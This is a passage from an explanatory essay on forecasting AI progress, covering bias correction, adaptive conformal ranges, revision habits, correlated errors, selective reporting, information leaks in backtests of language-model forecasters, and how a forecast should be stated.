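where τ is the size of bias that the forecaster considered plausible before looking at the record. With τ at 0.3, w is 0.44 and the forecast moves from 60% to 63%. If the record grew to 40 independent forecasts with the same mean and spread, w would be 0.89 and the forecast would move to 66%, almost the same as with a full shift. With a mean of 0.27 and a spread of 0.68, it takes about 25 independent forecasts to distinguish the bias from zero.

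The Federal Reserve does not shift its forecasts to correct for past average errors. Reifschneider and Tulip argue that much of the average error over 20 years comes from a few rare events, such as the financial crisis, and that forecasters learn from systematic mistakes. Similarly, Epoch AI's analyst does not think that forecasters as a whole should learn much from having guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified. If forecasters have already adjusted for last year's errors, a statistical shift corrects for the same errors twice.

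But forecasters don't always learn quickly. From 1996 to 2015, forecasts of interest rates on short-term US government debt made more than three years ahead were 1.8 percentage points too high on average, and they had tended to be too high since the mid-1980s. An error that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute part of it to a slow fall in the normal level of interest rates, which was hard to detect at the time. Lowering later forecasts by a correction estimated in the 1990s would probably have improved them.

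Shifting a forecast to correct for a past error is easier to defend when the cause of the error will probably still apply. The Cybench error doesn't meet that condition. Many respondents wrongly expected companies to hold back high scores, and forecasters can now drop that assumption without changing their forecasts for other benchmarks. For the new 60% forecast, the record supports a shift of at most three points, and no shift would also be reasonable. The record supports the wide range much more strongly than any shift.

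### When the record itself ages

A record of forecast errors can become outdated like any other measurement. After the financial crisis, the root-mean-square errors of growth and unemployment forecasts rose substantially, so ranges built from earlier errors would have been too narrow. The Federal Reserve drops the oldest year from its record each time a new one is complete. A 20-year window includes rare shocks but responds slowly to a lasting change.

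Another option is to give recent errors more weight. If each error counts for λ times as much as the one after it, even an endless record is worth no more than

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

equally weighted errors. With λ at 0.95, the limit is 39. Someone who makes one independent forecast a year and halves the weight of each error every year never has more than the equivalent of three. That is too few to estimate a bias, so anyone who discounts old AI forecasts this quickly should give up on shifting and use the record only for the width of the range.

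Conformal inference is a family of methods that turn past errors into a range without assuming a normal curve. Suppose a forecaster has four past errors, and the next error is equally likely to have any rank in size among the five. It has a one-in-five chance of being the largest, so a range that extends by the largest past error in each direction contains the outcome 80% of the time. In the worked example, the largest past error is Cybench's 1.03, and the range around 60% runs from 35% to 81%. This almost matches the unshifted range from the normal curve.

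The method fails if new errors tend to be larger than old ones, as they might be after a structural break. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the width after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the ranges, which is 0.2 for 80% ranges, and αₜ is the share used to set the range for forecast t. If the outcome falls outside the range, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The size of each adjustment to αₜ depends on γ.

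With γ at 0.05 and αₜ at 0.20, a miss lowers the next value to 0.16, so the next range covers 84% of past errors. A success raises it to 0.21, which gives a 79% range. Four successes undo the effect of one miss. A larger γ makes the ranges adjust faster to change but also makes them swing between too wide and too narrow.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with 90% ranges built from the previous 1,250 trading days. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, ranges with a fixed α missed far too often during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to the target. The paper's main comparison shows four stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined. A version that gives recent misses more weight produced almost identical results.

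The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data change. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ at 0.2 and γ at 0.05, this is 17/T. To bring it down to five percentage points takes 340 forecasts, or more than 28 years of monthly ones. After 20 forecasts, the limit is 85 points and guarantees almost nothing. Actual coverage is often much better than this worst case, but a short record of AI forecasts gets no useful promise from the formula.

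The guarantee also covers only the average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee, which applies to each new forecast but requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An adaptive method could miss every outcome for several months after a sudden jump in AI capability, then make up for it with very wide ranges. If enough misses push αₜ below zero, the next range includes every possible value, which counts as a success but is useless to a planner.

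Year-ahead forecasts are also harder to correct because their outcomes arrive late. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast and leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. Someone who forecasts AI capability one year ahead every month has issued 12 forecasts before the first outcome arrives. If the pace of progress changes, all 12 may miss for the same reason, because the method could not adjust before they were issued. A forecaster who also makes one-month forecasts will notice the change sooner, although the errors in those forecasts cannot directly set the width of a one-year range.

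### Frequent small updates

Forecasters can also revise a forecast before its outcome is known. Atanasov and colleagues studied how people did this in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The data contain more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Participants could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed.

The study measured how often forecasters revised their estimates separately from how large each revision was. If a forecaster goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9%, the average revision is 28 points. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled ones tended to re-enter their original number or to make rare, large changes.

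Part of this pattern reflects skill that the forecasters already had. People who revised in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Frequent revisers looked up more information and improved over time. An experiment gives some evidence of cause and effect. The research team randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, as its members explain in Scientific American. The trained group then made smaller and more frequent revisions and was more accurate. The training could also have improved accuracy in other ways, so this does not prove that smaller steps were the reason.

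A simple calculation shows why frequent revisions should usually be small. Suppose a new time-horizon result is one doubling above what a forecaster expected, and the measurement has a typical error of 0.4 doublings. If the forecaster's own uncertainty about the current level was 0.3 doublings, the best estimate moves by

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36 doublings

or 28%. A forecaster who has not looked at the evidence for a year might have an uncertainty of 0.8 doublings. The same result should then move the estimate by 0.8 doublings, or 74%.

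AI forecasts sometimes need large revisions too. If several independent tests find the same jump, a small revision is not enough. The tournament's questions were about world politics, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for AI benchmarks. A long run of revisions in one direction can also be correct. For example, the probability that a model will pass some test by December should fall with every month that no model passes it.

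### How a record can mislead

In the Federal Reserve's data, the correlation between different forecasters' errors was typically between 0.85 and 0.98, so adding forecasters to the record adds little evidence. Errors on different AI benchmarks are probably correlated too, which makes their spread look too small, because measuring each error's distance from the average error leaves out anything that shifts them all together. If the four benchmark errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is about 0.96 rather than 0.68. An 80% range around an unshifted 60% would then run from about 24% to 88%.

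Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of many questions that depend on one election with even odds. A forecaster who commits to one winner has a 50% chance of an excellent score on all of them. In the simplest case, where the election settles every answer, this forecaster's Brier score is either 0 (perfect) or 1 (the worst possible), which averages 0.5. An honest forecaster who answers 50% always scores 0.25, which is better on average but loses to the gambler half the time. Someone who tops a one-year leaderboard for forecasts about AI may likewise have made one lucky bet on the pace of progress.

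Forecasters may also choose which results to reveal. For the 2025 survey, the AI Futures Project reported the ranks of staff members who had agreed to be named. Three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but nobody outside the group can tell how the rest of the staff did. If ten people of average skill entered such a contest, the best of them would on average finish around the 91st percentile by luck alone. Lifland had a good reason to stay anonymous on the leaderboard, because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method.

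Choosing which questions to answer creates a similar bias, because easy questions produce good scores. Atanasov and colleagues therefore compared each forecaster only with others who had answered the same question. A forecaster working alone can reduce both biases by publishing every forecast before the outcome is known.

Questions that resolve early also distort a record. Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 50% chance each of happening by 2030, and three have happened by 2026. Scoring only the resolved questions gives three events out of three, which makes it look as though the forecaster underestimates the pace of progress. But if two of the other seven happen by 2030, the forecasts will have been perfectly calibrated. Cotra's August review of her ten tasks for 2026 had the same problem, because only successes could be final by then. A record should include a question only after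 its deadline, even if the answer is known sooner.

### Later information in backtests

A backtest can produce a long record quickly, but only if the method has no access to later information, which is hard to ensure when the forecaster is a language model. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the question will be scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a model that knew they had resolved by August 2024.

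Search engines also leak information. Paleka and colleagues searched for a Nobel Peace Prize winner and limited the results to the months before the announcement. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them by what later turned out to matter. A search for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 brought up US politics, a connection few people would have made before the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

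Some models appear to have information about events after the stated end of their training data, so that date is not a safe boundary for a backtest. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after it, or using only events from after the model's release. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that AI systems can match the best human forecasters, partly because many of the studies report leaks.

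Backtests can leak information through revised data. A backtest that simulates a forecast from August 2025 but starts from METR's revised time horizon for GPT-5, 214 minutes instead of the original 137, uses a number that nobody had at the time. This will make the method look better or worse than it was, depending on how the outcome was measured. Researchers can prevent this by saving each value with its publication date instead of overwriting it. Costa recorded releases, results and corrections as separate dated events in his audit for a similar purpose.

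### What a forecast should state

A forecast can add to a useful record only if others can later tell what it meant and whether it still applied. It should give the date of the measurement it starts from, the conditions it assumes, a range and the events that would void it. In May 2026, for example, a forecaster could have written:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, published by METR on 8 May 2026 |
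| Forecast | The longest published 80% horizon on 31 December 2026 will be 12 hours |
| 80% range | 7 to 21 hours |
| Conditions | Horizons double about every four months; METR uses the same tasks and scoring |
| Void if | METR stops publishing 80% horizons, or changes the tasks without retesting enough older models to link the results; a government order stops the training of new models |

The range uses the variance formula for an extended trend, with the same illustrative values as before. Once forecasters have a record of errors at a lag of about eight months, they can replace those values with the measured spread of those errors.

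The forecast depends on an assumed growth rate, but an error in that rate doesn't void it. If horizons double every six months instead, the forecast was wrong and should be recorded as a miss. Forecasters have to list in advance the events that would void a forecast, or they will be tempted to discard their worst misses. AI Digest's unresolved question about OpenAI's persuasion rating shows why such a list is useful.

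A planner also needs a probability for each event that would void the forecast. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that a government stops training, the range of 7 to 21 hours covers 80% of outcomes in the remaining 90% of cases, which is 72% of all cases. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster should publish a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged, so that both can be scored later.
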